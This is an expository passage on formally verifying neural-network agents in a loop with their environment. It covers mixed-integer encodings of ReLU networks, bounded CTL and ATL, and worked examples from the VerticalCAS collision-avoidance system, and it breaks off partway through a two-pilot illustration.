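# Verifying strategic and temporal properties of systems with neural-network agents

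## Background: agents in a loop, temporal logic and integer programming

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. The proof covers every case the specification allows, whereas testing covers only the cases someone chose to run. Engineers have long verified computer chips and communication protocols, which people designed piece by piece. A trained neural network is harder to verify because its behavior comes from numbers fitted to data, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers what the network will do on a new input.

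Between 2017 and 2020 Alessio Lomuscio and colleagues at Imperial College London worked out how to verify systems in which such a network runs in a loop. The network takes the state of an environment as input, an action follows, the environment changes, and the new state becomes the network's next input. Some of their questions were temporal (are the aircraft safe ten seconds from now, whatever happens?) and some were strategic (does this pilot have a way of acting that keeps them safe, whatever the other pilot does?). They answered both kinds by translating the system and the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of constraint problem for which good commercial solvers exist.

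### One output, then a loop

The simplest question about a network, which concerns a single evaluation, is whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given set. If the set contains all the bad outputs and the answer is no, the network is safe on the whole region.

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, analysed a small neural-network controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller's input is four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), and its output is two scores, one for pushing the cart left and one for pushing it right. They looked for a state in which the pole leans four to five degrees to the right, the cart is near the middle and everything is moving slowly, but the score for pushing right does not exceed the other by at least 100. They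 showed that no such state exists, which sampling could not have established because there are infinitely many states to check.

Checking a single output doesn't establish whether the pole stays up. The controller might correctly push right but overshoot, and the outcome then depends on its output in the next state, which that push produced. Even many single-output checks can't guarantee that the pole stays up unless someone also works out which states the controller will reach. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) describes a check that stops at the network's output as open-loop, and one that follows the output into the environment and back to the network as closed-loop.

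All of this work depends on a particular kind of network. A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and then applies a fixed function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) that function, in every layer but the last, is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

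The graph of a ReLU is two straight pieces that meet at zero. Chaining such functions with weighted sums gives a piecewise linear function: the space of inputs splits into finitely many regions, and on each region the output is a linear function of the input (plus a constant). Within one region, any question about the network is ordinary linear algebra. The difficulty is the number of regions. The cart controller has three hidden layers of 16 units, and each of these 48 units can be on or off, which allows about 280 trillion combinations. No input can produce most of them, but it isn't known in advance which ones a checker can skip. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) notes that even the single-output question is NP-complete. Checking a proposed input is easy, since one just runs the network on it, but no known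 method finds such an input quickly in every case.

### States, paths and trees

A state is a list of numbers that describes the environment at one moment. Akintunde and colleagues (2018) use the running example of an agent that has to hold a pendulum upright. The state consists of the pendulum's angle from vertical, in radians, and its angular velocity. The agent applies a torque, and a twentieth of a second later the environment is in a new state. This step is a transition, and a path is a sequence of states in which each follows from the previous one by a transition.

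They asked, for instance, whether a pendulum that starts at or slightly to the right of vertical, perhaps with some swing further right, could still be more than π/100 (about 0.031) off vertical after two steps. It could, and their tool returned the path:

(0.049, 0.115) → (0.045, −0.075) → (0.037, −0.176).

The agent applied a torque of −1.54 and then one of −0.93. Both push the right way, and two steps were simply too few.

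A transition system consists of a set S of states, a subset I of initial states, and a relation T that holds between a state and each of its possible successors. A path is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … in which every pair (sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) belongs to T. The pendulum is a special case in which each state has exactly one successor, so the starting state determines the whole path.

In most environments, a state can have several possible successors. Suppose two approaching aircraft each have a collision-avoidance system that issues an advisory to the pilot every second. The advisory narrows down the accelerations the pilot may apply but usually leaves more than one. If each pilot has two to choose from, every state has four possible successors, so the possible paths form a tree instead of a single line. The largest number of successors a state can have is the branching factor. With a branching factor of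 b, there are up to b^k paths of k steps from one starting state. For the two pilots, ten seconds gives up to 4¹⁰ paths, a little over a million. Akintunde and colleagues (2021) give a more general reason for branching: an agent that observes only part of its environment can't predict with certainty what its own action will do. For example, a walker on ice who heads forward may slide left or right instead.

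### Model checking, "every path" and "can enforce"

Model checking is a family of algorithms that decide whether a transition system satisfies a formula about time. According to *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France arrived at it independently in 1981. Users do not have to construct a proof by hand, and when a property fails, the algorithm usually produces a counterexample, which is a run of the system that ends in the failure. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples, and remarked that some people use model checkers only to find them.

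The persistent difficulty is state explosion. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten components with ten states each can give ten billion. Researchers found compact ways to represent very large sets of states, but the classical algorithms still assume that the number of states is finite. A pendulum's angle is a real number, so even a narrow range of angles contains infinitely many states, and an algorithm that visits them one at a time never finishes.

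The formulas come from temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In computation tree logic (CTL) each of these operators follows a quantifier over paths, either "on all paths" or "on some path". A CTL statement about the two aircraft would be: on every course of events, the aircraft are safely apart ten seconds from now. (In the Imperial group's aircraft example, the danger is a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally.)

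Neither quantifier expresses what a pilot is *able* to do. "On some path the aircraft are safe" can be true merely because the other pilot might cooperate, while "on all paths the aircraft are safe" is too strong, since it requires safety even when our pilot picks the worst available acceleration at every step. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, introduces ATL, a logic that can express this ability. For example, an ATL formula can state that the first pilot can act so that the aircraft are safely apart ten seconds from now, whatever the second pilot does.

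They define the truth of such a statement through a game. At each step, a protagonist makes the choices that belong to the named group of agents, and an antagonist makes all the others. The statement is true if the protagonist has a strategy that wins against any play by the antagonist. CTL's two quantifiers are the extreme cases. The statement reduces to "on some path" if the group contains every agent, since the antagonist then has no choices to make, and to "on all paths" if the group is empty.

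The difference already mattered for ordinary computer hardware. Alur and colleagues discuss a protocol for processors that share memory, whose designers wanted to ensure that no processor could be locked out forever. Engineers had specified this in CTL, but the CTL formula requires only that the processors can always cooperate to let a given one read and write. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access no matter what the others do, which is presumably what the designers wanted. In basic ATL, every player sees the whole state. Alur and colleagues show that when players see only part of it, model checking ATL is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

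### Mixed-integer linear programs

A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real-valued variables, usually with a quantity to maximize or minimize. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Verification is mainly concerned with feasibility, which means whether any assignment of values to the variables satisfies every constraint.

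The whole-number variables supply the "either/or". Let x be a real number and let d be 0 or 1, with

7d ≤ x ≤ 4 + 6d.

If d is 0, x lies between 0 and 4; if d is 1, x lies between 7 and 10. Adding the constraint 5 ≤ x ≤ 6 therefore leaves the program with no solution. If d could be a fraction, the program would have a solution, because d = ½ allows any x from 3.5 to 7. Linear constraints over real variables alone can't describe a set with a gap in it, so d must be a whole number to exclude the values between 4 and 7.

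A hidden unit in a ReLU network is an either/or of this kind, so one such variable per unit is enough to record which of the two straight pieces applies. Lomuscio and Maganti proved that the resulting program is feasible exactly when some input in the region gives an output in the set. MILP feasibility is NP-complete, so the problem is still hard after translation, but the translation lets us use solvers that others have spent years engineering, such as Gurobi, the commercial solver the Imperial group used.

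The theorem is exact, but computing with it is not quite exact because solvers round numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti allowed a tiny slack between the layers, totaling at most one millionth in most of their experiments, and had the solver look for the solution with the least slack. Akintunde and colleagues concede in the 2018 paper that rounding could in principle still produce a wrong answer, though they had not run into a case.

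### Looking k steps ahead

Bounded model checking came from hardware verification. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed it in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. They fix a number k, write one formula whose solutions are exactly the counterexamples of length k, and give it to a general-purpose solver, which avoids computing the full set of reachable states.

Biere and colleagues illustrate the method with a three-bit register. At each step the bits shift one place and a 0 should enter at the end, so that the register is empty after three shifts. A bug in the design makes a 1 enter instead. To find it, they write the first three states as nine unknown bits and constrain each state to follow from the one before. They also require that no state be all zeros and that the last state lead back to one of the three, so that the run can go on forever without the register emptying. Setting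 all nine bits to 1 satisfies these constraints and gives the counterexample.

If the solver finds no counterexample for a given k, the user raises k and tries again. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) explain in *Bounded Model Checking* that failing to find a counterexample proves that none exists only once k reaches a threshold that depends on the system. In most realistic cases, the computation becomes intractable before then. The chip industry still adopted the method within about three years because it found bugs quickly. It tended to outperform the older technique as long as k stayed below roughly 60 to 80 cycles.

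The Imperial group kept the aim of Biere and colleagues, which was to catch failures within a few steps of the start, but replaced their formulas over bits with integer programs. For a loop without branching, the program contains k copies of the network and k copies of the environment, chained so that the output of each is the input of the next, where k is the horizon. The method is sound and complete up to the horizon, meaning that every verdict of "holds" is correct and the procedure finds a violation if one exists, even though the starting states form a continuous range. It gives no guarantee beyond step k. Some bound is hard to avoid, because the verification problem for these systems is undecidable without one.

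### From one network to strategies, 2017 to 2020

At the time of the 2017 work on single networks, other groups were building tools for the same problem, including Reluplex, Planet and BaB. As far as Akintunde and colleagues could tell a year later, all of this work had developed in parallel and independently. None of these tools dealt with an environment.

The 2018 paper analysed the agent and its environment in a loop, for environments that respond to each action in only one way, and checked the pendulum up to eight steps ahead. The encoding requires both the agent and the environment to be piecewise linear, but the physics of a pendulum involves a sine. The paper therefore used additional networks, trained to approximate the non-linear parts. Strictly, the result applies to this approximation, whose errors matter more the further ahead one looks.

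A year later, *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to recurrent networks, which give the agent a memory of what it has observed. The environment still had only one response to each action.

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) lets the environment respond in several ways, so the system can have more than one future. It checks formulas of a bounded CTL, in which every temporal operator specifies a number of steps. To the authors' knowledge, this was the first sound and complete method for neural-network agents in a loop with such an environment. Other groups working on closed loops were mostly estimating the set of reachable states, and an overestimate can raise a false alarm.

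In the same year, *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, replaced CTL with a bounded form of ATL and the single agent with several. The paper describes this as the first treatment of strategic properties for systems with neural components. The network was the agent's policy in the earlier papers and picked its actions, but here it supplies the agent's perception, and an ordinary programmed rule lists the actions the agent may take. In the main example, the networks compute the advisories for two aircraft, and the pilots choose among the accelerations that the advisories permit. The property to check is that one pilot has a strategy that ensures the aircraft are safely apart after k steps.

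## How a neural agent and its environment are modeled

The Imperial group's two models differ in whether agents can choose their actions. In the neural agent-environment system, which has a single agent, the network determines the action, and all the uncertainty comes from the environment. In the neural interpreted system, which has several agents, the networks handle only perception, and each agent can choose among the actions its programmed rule permits. Questions about the agents' strategies are meaningful only because the agents have this choice.

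### One agent, with the network as its policy

In their 2021 journal paper, Akintunde and colleagues define the one-agent system by three components:

- The agent is a set of actions, Act, and a function prot that assigns one action to each state. A trained ReLU network computes prot, or several such networks joined by piecewise linear steps.
- The environment is a set S of states and a function t. Given a state and an action, t returns the set of states that may come next.
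- The set I contains the initial states.

A state s′ can follow a state s exactly when

s′ ∈ t(s, prot(s)).

In a small example, a walker on ice starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles and has to reach the opposite corner. The other two corners are holes. The state is the walker's tile, the actions are the four directions, and t returns up to three possible next tiles, one for the chosen direction and one for a slide to each side.

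The agent's network fixes one action per state, so only t makes the paths branch. The model has no probabilities, so a slide that happens once in a million steps counts as much as one that happens every time. This is suitable for a safety guarantee, but it means the model can't be used to determine how often the walker gets across. The agent also has no memory, so if its action should depend on an earlier event, the modeler has to store that event in the state.

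The papers justify the branching partly on the grounds that agents may observe only part of their surroundings, yet prot receives the whole state as input, which is a little confusing. These are consistent if the modeler leaves whatever the agent can't observe, such as the exact slope of the ice, out of the state and represents its effects as extra successors.

### What the restrictions rule out

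The definitions so far would fit almost any controller. Akintunde and colleagues add three restrictions so that the system can be turned into a finite mixed-integer program. The function t must be piecewise linear, the number of successors must stay below a fixed bound, and the initial states must be describable by linear constraints over real and integer variables.

A textbook control problem breaks two of these at once. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, studied a car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain speed. With position p, velocity v and a push u of −1, 0 or 1, each step is

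p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.0015(u + δ) − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where δ is a random disturbance that can take any value between −w and w. The first line is linear. The second contains a cosine, which isn't piecewise linear, and the disturbance gives each state infinitely many successors.

Fitting the car into the one-agent model requires replacing the cosine with a piecewise-linear function and the disturbance with a short list of values. In the 2020 conference paper, Akintunde and colleagues point out that such an approximation can be made as precise as needed. But as with the pendulum, the result applies to the real car only if there is a bound on how far the approximate model and the car can diverge in k steps. Julian and Kochenderfer instead divided the state space into small cells and used the cosine's highest and lowest values on each cell, which covers every possible motion of the car but also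 some impossible ones.

Initial states are less restricted. The set can be a box, a polygon or a list of separate values, but a disc must be approximated by a polygon. The set must include its boundary, because mixed-integer programs can't express strict inequalities.

### VerticalCAS

The group's main example comes from the same paper by Julian and Kochenderfer. VerticalCAS is a simplified collision-avoidance system, loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, the next-generation system for commercial aircraft. One aircraft, the ownship, carries the system. The other, the intruder, flies level. The state has four components:

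- h, the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, in feet (so a negative h means that the intruder is below);
- ḣ, the ownship's climb rate, which is negative when it descends;
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally;
- adv, the previous advisory.

Each of the nine possible advisories, the values of adv, has its own network. The network for the previous advisory takes h, ḣ and τ as inputs and outputs nine scores, and the pilot receives the advisory with the highest score. Selecting a network and taking the highest score are both piecewise linear operations, so the whole procedure qualifies as prot. The agent is the advisory system, and the pilot is part of the environment. Because the pilot can respond more or less sharply, t returns several states.

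Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot accelerate at any rate within a range. For "climb at least 1500", for example, the range runs from g/4 to g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 32.2 ft/s². A continuous range means infinitely many successors, so Akintunde and colleagues cut it to three equally spaced values. JuliaReach's *Vertical Collision Avoidance System (VerticalCAS)*, an independent version of the example written to demonstrate a different verification tool, lists the values for every advisory:

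| Advisory | Instruction | Accelerations the pilot may choose (ft/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COC | Clear of conflict | −4.03, 0 or 4.03 |
| DNC | Do not climb | −10.73, −9.39 or −8.05 |
| DND | Do not descend | 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 |
| DES1500 | Descend at least 1500 ft/min | −10.73, −9.39 or −8.05 |
| CL1500 | Climb at least 1500 ft/min | 8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 |
| SDES1500, SDES2500 | Strengthen descent to at least 1500 or 2500 ft/min | −10.73 |
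| SCL1500, SCL2500 | Strengthen climb to at least 1500 or 2500 ft/min | 10.73 |

A pilot whose climb rate already complies with the advisory keeps it constant, so the acceleration is 0. (JuliaReach adds the condition that the advisory is the same as a second ago.) If a is the chosen acceleration, the state one second later is

h′ = h − ḣ − a/2

ḣ′ = ḣ + a

τ′ = τ − 1,

and adv′ is the new advisory.

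### Three seconds by hand

Akintunde and colleagues start the ownship between 129 and 133 feet above the intruder and descending toward it, with τ = 25 and "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory. They call a state unsafe if h is between −100 and 100. In one violation their tool found, the ownship starts with a climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, the networks output CL1500 at every step, and the pilot responds with the weakest permitted acceleration, g/4 = 8.05 ft/s².

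This trace is easy to reproduce. The start is h = −129, and the first step gives

h = −129 + 22.5 − 4.025 = −110.525.

The climb rate rises by 8.05 each second, and the rest follows in the same way:

| Seconds | h (ft) | ḣ (ft/s) | τ (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −129 | −22.5 | 25 |
| 1 | −110.525 | −14.45 | 24 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −6.4 | 23 |
| 3 | −97.725 | 1.65 | 22 |

After two seconds the ownship is outside the zone by about an inch, and after three it is inside. The last row matches the state that the journal paper prints. (The conference paper has −97.719 for the same state, a difference of less than a tenth of an inch.)

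What about a pilot who responds more sharply? If the accelerations in the three seconds are a₁, a₂ and a₃, substituting each step into the next gives

h₃ = h₀ − 3ḣ₀ − (2.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ + 0.5a₃).

The first acceleration affects the final h five times as much as the last. Three accelerations with three possible values each give 27 paths. If the advisory stays at CL1500, only four of the paths from h₀ = −129 end in the zone, and all four begin with the weakest response. So "on all paths, the aircraft are safe after three seconds" is false here, although most of the paths are safe. From h₀ = −133, the bottom of the starting range, even the weakest response at every step keeps the aircraft out of the zone, with a final h of −101.725.

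The same arithmetic shows that verification can miss a violation if the model keeps only one acceleration from the range instead of three. The JuliaReach run followed only the middle acceleration for each advisory, and from this climb rate it reported no violation in ten seconds. This agrees with the formula, which puts the ownship no closer to the zone than about −102.8 at 9.39 ft/s².

Strictly speaking, a verdict of "safe" covers only pilots who use exactly the three listed accelerations. While the advisory stays the same, h₃ is a linear function of the accelerations, so its extremes occur at g/4 and g/3, which are both on the list. In this example the extremes are only 12 feet apart and the zone is 200 feet high, so if both are outside the zone, they are on the same side of it, and so is every intermediate response. But an acceleration between the listed values could lead to a state in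 which the networks output a different advisory, and then this argument fails.

It also covers only pilots who respond immediately. Julian and Kochenderfer kept the full range of accelerations and showed that no near mid-air collision can occur within their limits. They could no longer guarantee this when they let the pilot accelerate at up to g/2 or lag behind the advisories by up to three seconds. Representing a lag in the one-agent model would require storing the last few advisories in the state.

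The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the system's safety because they checked different properties. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be close both vertically and horizontally, and in the trace above they are still 22 seconds from being close horizontally. Julian and Kochenderfer checked the vertical gap at τ = 0. The scores that the networks learned also penalize a near collision only at τ = 0, so training did not discourage a brief pass through the zone at τ = 22. Akintunde and colleagues report that the ownship eventually leaves the zone. Their property is a good test of the method, but a violation of it is weak evidence of a fault in VerticalCAS.

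### Feet per second or feet per minute

Both of the group's papers on the one-agent model mistakenly give the advisories in feet per second, as in "climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. Julian and Kochenderfer give this rate as 1500 feet per minute, or 25 ft/s, and JuliaReach uses the same value. The documentation of pycasx, another implementation, also gives the ownship's vertical rate in feet per minute. The error probably arose because the update h′ = h − ḣ − a/2 is correct only if ḣ is in feet per second, and the climb rate was converted but the advisories were not.

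The three-second trace is the same whether the CL1500 threshold is in ft/min or ft/s, since a pilot descending at 22.5 ft/s is far from complying in either case. The unit matters over a longer horizon. Under a steady CL1500, the pilot reaches 1500 ft/min (25 ft/s) after five seconds at g/3 or six at g/4, and then stops accelerating. If the threshold in the program were really 1500 ft/s, the pilot would accelerate for the whole ten-second horizon.

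It is also unclear which unit the networks expect. JuliaReach's code stores the climb rate in feet per second. It multiplies the rate by 60 to test whether the pilot complies, but it gives the networks the unconverted rate divided by 5000. That divisor is the width of the range −2500 to 2500 that Julian and Kochenderfer give in feet per minute. If the training data were in feet per minute, a descent of 22.5 ft/s (1350 ft/min) reaches the networks as 22.5 ft/min, which is almost level flight. Such a mismatch would not invalidate the verification of the system as modeled, but that system would differ from the VerticalCAS that Julian and Kochenderfer designed.

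### Several agents, with the network as perception

The one-agent model can't express what a pilot is able to do, because it represents the pilot only as branching inside t. Akintunde and colleagues therefore model the pilots as agents in their 2020 paper on strategic abilities. They have in mind a design common in autonomous vehicles, where a network interprets the camera images and conventional code decides how to steer.

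Each agent in a neural interpreted system has:

- a private state, such as its own speed;
- a percept, which is the latest output of its perception network;
- a finite set of actions, with a programmed rule that maps the private state and the percept to the actions permitted at that moment (always at least one);
- an update rule for the private state.

The environment has a state, actions, a rule for permitted actions and an update rule, but no percept. A global state lists the private states and percepts of all the agents along with the state of the environment. The system moves from one global state to the next in a fixed cycle:

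1. **Choose.** Every agent picks an action that its rule permits, and so does the environment.
2. **Act.** They all carry out their actions at the same time.
3. **Update.** The update rules compute the new private states and the new state of the environment. Each of them may depend on everybody's actions.
4. **Observe.** Each agent's network takes the new state of the environment, the agent's new private state and its old percept, and outputs the new percept.

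Once the agents and the environment have each chosen an action, the next global state is determined. All branching therefore comes from these choices, and the model records who made each one. In the one-agent model, the function t returns a set of successors without attributing them to anyone. This is enough to check whether a property holds on all paths, but not whether a particular pilot can ensure it. Events that no agent controls, such as a gust of wind, are modeled as actions of the environment.

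The networks and update rules must be piecewise linear, the action sets must be finite, and the initial states must be describable by linear constraints. The regions where basic statements such as "safe" hold must also have a piecewise linear description. A vertical gap of more than 100 feet has one, but a straight-line distance of more than 500 feet involves a square root, so its circular boundary would have to be approximated by a polygon.

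The camera example is hard to fit into this model because the network's input has to come from the state. The modeler must either put the pixels into the state or define a piecewise linear function that maps object positions to an image. The group's experiments avoid this problem because their percept is an advisory computed from a few numbers.

### Both aircraft have the system

In the two-aircraft version, which the paper calls VCAS[2], the intruder can also climb or descend and has its own VerticalCAS. Each pilot is an agent whose private state is the aircraft's climb rate and whose percept is the current advisory. The actions are accelerations. If the climb rate complies with the advisory, the programmed rule permits only an acceleration of 0. Otherwise, it permits the accelerations associated with that advisory. The environment stores h, both climb rates and τ, and has a single dummy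 action, so only the pilots make choices.

The networks now have four inputs, since the other aircraft's climb rate matters too. The ownship's networks receive (h, ḣ_own, ḣ_int, τ). The intruder's receive (−h, ḣ_int, ḣ_own, τ), which is the same encounter from the other cockpit. The gap changes by

h′ = h − (ḣ_own − ḣ_int) − (a_own − a_int)/2.

A pilot's rule uses far less information than the networks do. The networks take the altitude gap as input, but the pilot receives only the resulting advisory, which is one of nine values.

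Akintunde and colleagues again had to choose which accelerations to keep, and this time allowed each pilot two at each step. The possible accelerations are 0 and five magnitudes from 3.0 to 11.7 ft/s², each in either direction. Some of these fall outside the range Julian and Kochenderfer assumed, which had an upper limit of 10.73 ft/s², so the one-aircraft and two-aircraft results are based on slightly different models of the pilot.

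The initial state already includes a percept, which is "clear of conflict" for both pilots. They therefore make their first choice under that advisory, regardless of what the networks would output for the starting position. In the one-aircraft version, the networks run before the pilot's first response.

All the encounters start inside the danger zone with τ = 25, the ownship descending at 5 ft/s and the intruder climbing at 5 ft/s. The initial gap h is within 2 feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90. At the three positive values, the ownship is below the intruder, so the aircraft are already moving apart at 10 ft/s. At −30, the ownship is above the intruder and they are closing.

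Suppose, for illustration, that h starts at 88 feet and each pilot may accelerate at 3.0 ft/s² upward or downward. If the ownship's pilot pushes down and the intruder's pilot pulls up, the gap after one second is 88 + 10 + 3 = 101 feet, just outside the zone. If both push down, their accelerations cancel and the gap is 98 feet, still inside. If the ownship's pilot pulls up instead, the gap is at most 98 feet. So the aircraft can reach safety within one second, but the ownship's pilot can't guarantee it alone.

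## Bounded CTL and bounded ATL: what can be asked

Akintunde and colleagues write specifications for the one-agent model in bounded CTL, and specifications for the multi-agent model in bounded ATL.

### Bounded CTL

A formula of bounded CTL is true or false in a given state. Akintunde and colleagues build formulas from four kinds of expression, where φ and ψ are formulas and k is a number of steps:

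- a strict linear inequality on the components of the state, such as h > 100 or x₁ + x₂ < 2;
- φ ∧ ψ ("and") and φ ∨ ψ ("or");
- EX^k φ, which is true if φ is true k steps later on at least one path;
- AX^k φ, which is true if φ is true k steps later on every path.

They took the idea of attaching step counts from Real-Time Computation Tree Logic, an earlier variant of CTL. (Their formal definition numbers the states of a path from 1, so a literal reading would make AX¹ φ a statement about the present state. The explanations and the encoding make it clear that they mean k steps later.)

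A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true in every initial state, so a system can fail to satisfy both a formula and its negation. In the three-second VerticalCAS example, a path from a height of 129 feet above the intruder ends in the danger zone, but from 133 feet every path avoids it, provided the advisory stays at CL1500. So the system satisfies neither "on every path, safe after three seconds" nor its negation, "on some path, unsafe after three seconds".

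### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

The four kinds of expression are enough to define the usual temporal operators with a deadline:

| Operator | Definition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EF^k φ | EX¹ φ ∨ … ∨ EX^k φ | Some path reaches φ within k steps |
| AG^k φ | AX¹ φ ∧ … ∧ AX^k φ | φ is true at every step up to k, on every path |
| EG^k φ | EX¹ (φ ∧ EG^(k−1) φ) | Some single path keeps φ true at every step up to k |
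| AF^k φ | AX¹ (φ ∨ AF^(k−1) φ) | Every path reaches φ within k steps |

For k = 1, EG and AF are simply EX¹ φ and AX¹ φ.

Unlike EF and AG, EG and AF need nesting. Suppose there are only two possible courses of events. In the first, the aircraft are safe after one second but not after two, and in the second, they are safe after two seconds but not after one. EX¹ safe and EX² safe are then both true, but EG² safe is false because neither course keeps the aircraft safe at both moments. Similarly, AX¹ safe and AX² safe are both false, but AF² safe is true because the aircraft are safe at one of the two moments in each course.

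The walker on ice shows what the operators can distinguish. Number the nine tiles row by row, with the start at tile 1, the holes at 3 and 7, and the goal at 9. The state is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the walker's tile and 0 for the rest. "Not in a hole" is then x₃ < 0.1 ∧ x₇ < 0.1, and "at the goal" is x₉ > 0.9. (The thresholds look odd because the logic has no equals sign.) In one example from Akintunde and colleagues, the policy is to go down from tile 1, left from 2, up from 4, right from 5, down from 6 and right from 8. Assume that a walker who slides into the edge of the grid stays put. Then:

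- AG^k "not in a hole" is true for every k. The policy never heads for a hole, and none of the possible slides leads into one.
- EF^k "at the goal" is false for k = 3 and true from k = 4 onward, since the shortest route takes four steps.
- AF^k "at the goal" is false for every k, because the walker may slide against the edge at tile 1 every time and never leave it.

The paper's success property is stricter than AF^k because it requires every path to avoid the holes for k − 1 steps and be at the goal at exactly step k.

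None of the four operators in the table counts the present state. This matters for encounters that begin inside the danger zone, where AG^k safe can still be true if every path leaves the zone in the first second and stays out. Bounded until does count it. E(φ U^k ψ) means that some path reaches ψ within k steps and keeps φ true until then, and its definition is

E(φ U¹ ψ) = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ EX¹ ψ)

E(φ U^k ψ) = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ EX¹ E(φ U^(k−1) ψ)) for k > 1.

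If ψ is already true, the formula is true at once. The version for all paths has A in place of E.

Nesting allows deadlines that start partway through an execution. For example, AG¹⁰ (safe ∨ AF⁵ safe) means that if the aircraft are in the danger zone at any point in the first ten seconds, they leave it within the next five. Its truth depends on states up to 15 seconds ahead, so the horizon is the sum of the nested step counts.

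### Doing without "not"

Bounded CTL has no negation sign, but every operator has a partner that does the same job. To negate a formula, swap "and" with "or" and E with A, and reverse the inequalities. For instance, "it is not the case that on every path h > 100 after three steps" becomes "on some path h ≤ 100 after three steps", or in general

¬AX^k φ = EX^k ¬φ and ¬EX^k φ = AX^k ¬φ.

Bounded CTL allows only strict inequalities, so h ≤ 100 is not one of its formulas. The restriction exists because the verification procedure looks for a violation by translating the negated specification into a mixed-integer program, and such programs can't contain strict inequalities. Negating a strict inequality gives a non-strict one, which the program can contain.

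In the 2020 conference paper, Akintunde and colleagues suggest replacing a constraint such as h ≥ 100 with h > 100 − ε for some small ε, although this loses completeness. A state that misses the threshold by less than ε then counts as satisfying it. This hardly matters for an altitude in feet, and the solver's rounding tolerance introduces a similar imprecision.

### Bounded ATL

Bounded ATL replaces "some path" and "every path" with operators that name a group of agents, the coalition Γ, which may include the environment. In the grammar that Akintunde and colleagues give, a formula is a basic statement such as "safe", a combination of formulas with "and" or "or", or one of these:

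- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X^k φ: the agents in Γ can bring about φ at step k.
- ΓX^k φ: the agents in Γ can't prevent φ at step k.

The single-step formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ is true if the members of Γ have permitted actions such that, for all permitted actions of everyone else, φ is true in the next state. The formula ΓX φ is true if, for all permitted actions of the members of Γ, everyone else has permitted actions such that φ is true in the next state. Pauly (1999) had already built a logic around single-step ability in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, borrowing the notion from social choice theory, in which a coalition is "alpha-effective" for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee an outcome in that set.

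For k steps, the same pattern repeats k times. With two steps, ⟨⟨own⟩⟩X² safe means that

there is an action a₁ of the ownship's pilot such that for every action b₁ of the intruder's pilot,
there is an action a₂ such that for every action b₂, the aircraft are safe.

The action a₂ comes after b₁ in this list, so it may depend on b₁, but a₁ may not. Akintunde and colleagues prove that ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X^k φ is equivalent to writing ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X k times in front of φ, and likewise for Γ. So k-step ability in this logic is single-step ability, nested. (The papers call the logic bATL∗, after a more permissive relative of ATL, but every X^k comes directly after a coalition, as in basic ATL.)

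The definition of ΓX^k φ requires only that the other agents have *some* response to Γ's actions that leads to φ at step k. The paper misleadingly describes this as φ being true at step k "irrespective of the actions" of Γ, which sounds like a guarantee. Its experiments use the weaker, correct reading that the intruder has no strategy to keep the aircraft from being safe.

Negation works as in bounded CTL, so ¬⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X^k φ is equivalent to ΓX^k ¬φ. For example, saying that a group can't ensure the system is safe after k steps is the same as saying it can't prevent the system from being unsafe then. The derived operators also carry over, with ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(φ U^k ψ) defined as ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(φ U^(k−1) ψ)) for k > 1.

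As in the original ATL, CTL's operators are special cases of ATL's. If Γ contains all the agents and the environment, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ is equivalent to EX φ. For the same Γ, ΓX φ is equivalent to AX φ, because nobody is left to respond, so φ must be true after every combination of actions. In the two-aircraft model, Γ needs to contain only the two pilots, because the environment has only a dummy action. If the environment could choose to send a gust of wind, ⟨⟨own, int⟩⟩X safe would be stronger than EX safe, because the pilots would have to stay safe whether or not it did.

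Coalitions can also change within a formula. Alur and colleagues describe a train that must request permission before it enters a railroad crossing. The bounded ATL formula

⟨⟨train⟩⟩X (request ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X grant ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X no-grant)

means that the train can make a request, after which the controller is free to grant it or not. No CTL formula captures this division of power.

### Two pilots and one choice each

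Suppose two aircraft are approaching each other at the same altitude, and each pilot must either climb or descend. The pilots choose at the same moment, and they are safe only if one climbs and the other descends.

| | Intruder climbs | Intruder descends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ownship climbs** | unsafe | safe |
| **Ownship descends** | safe | unsafe |

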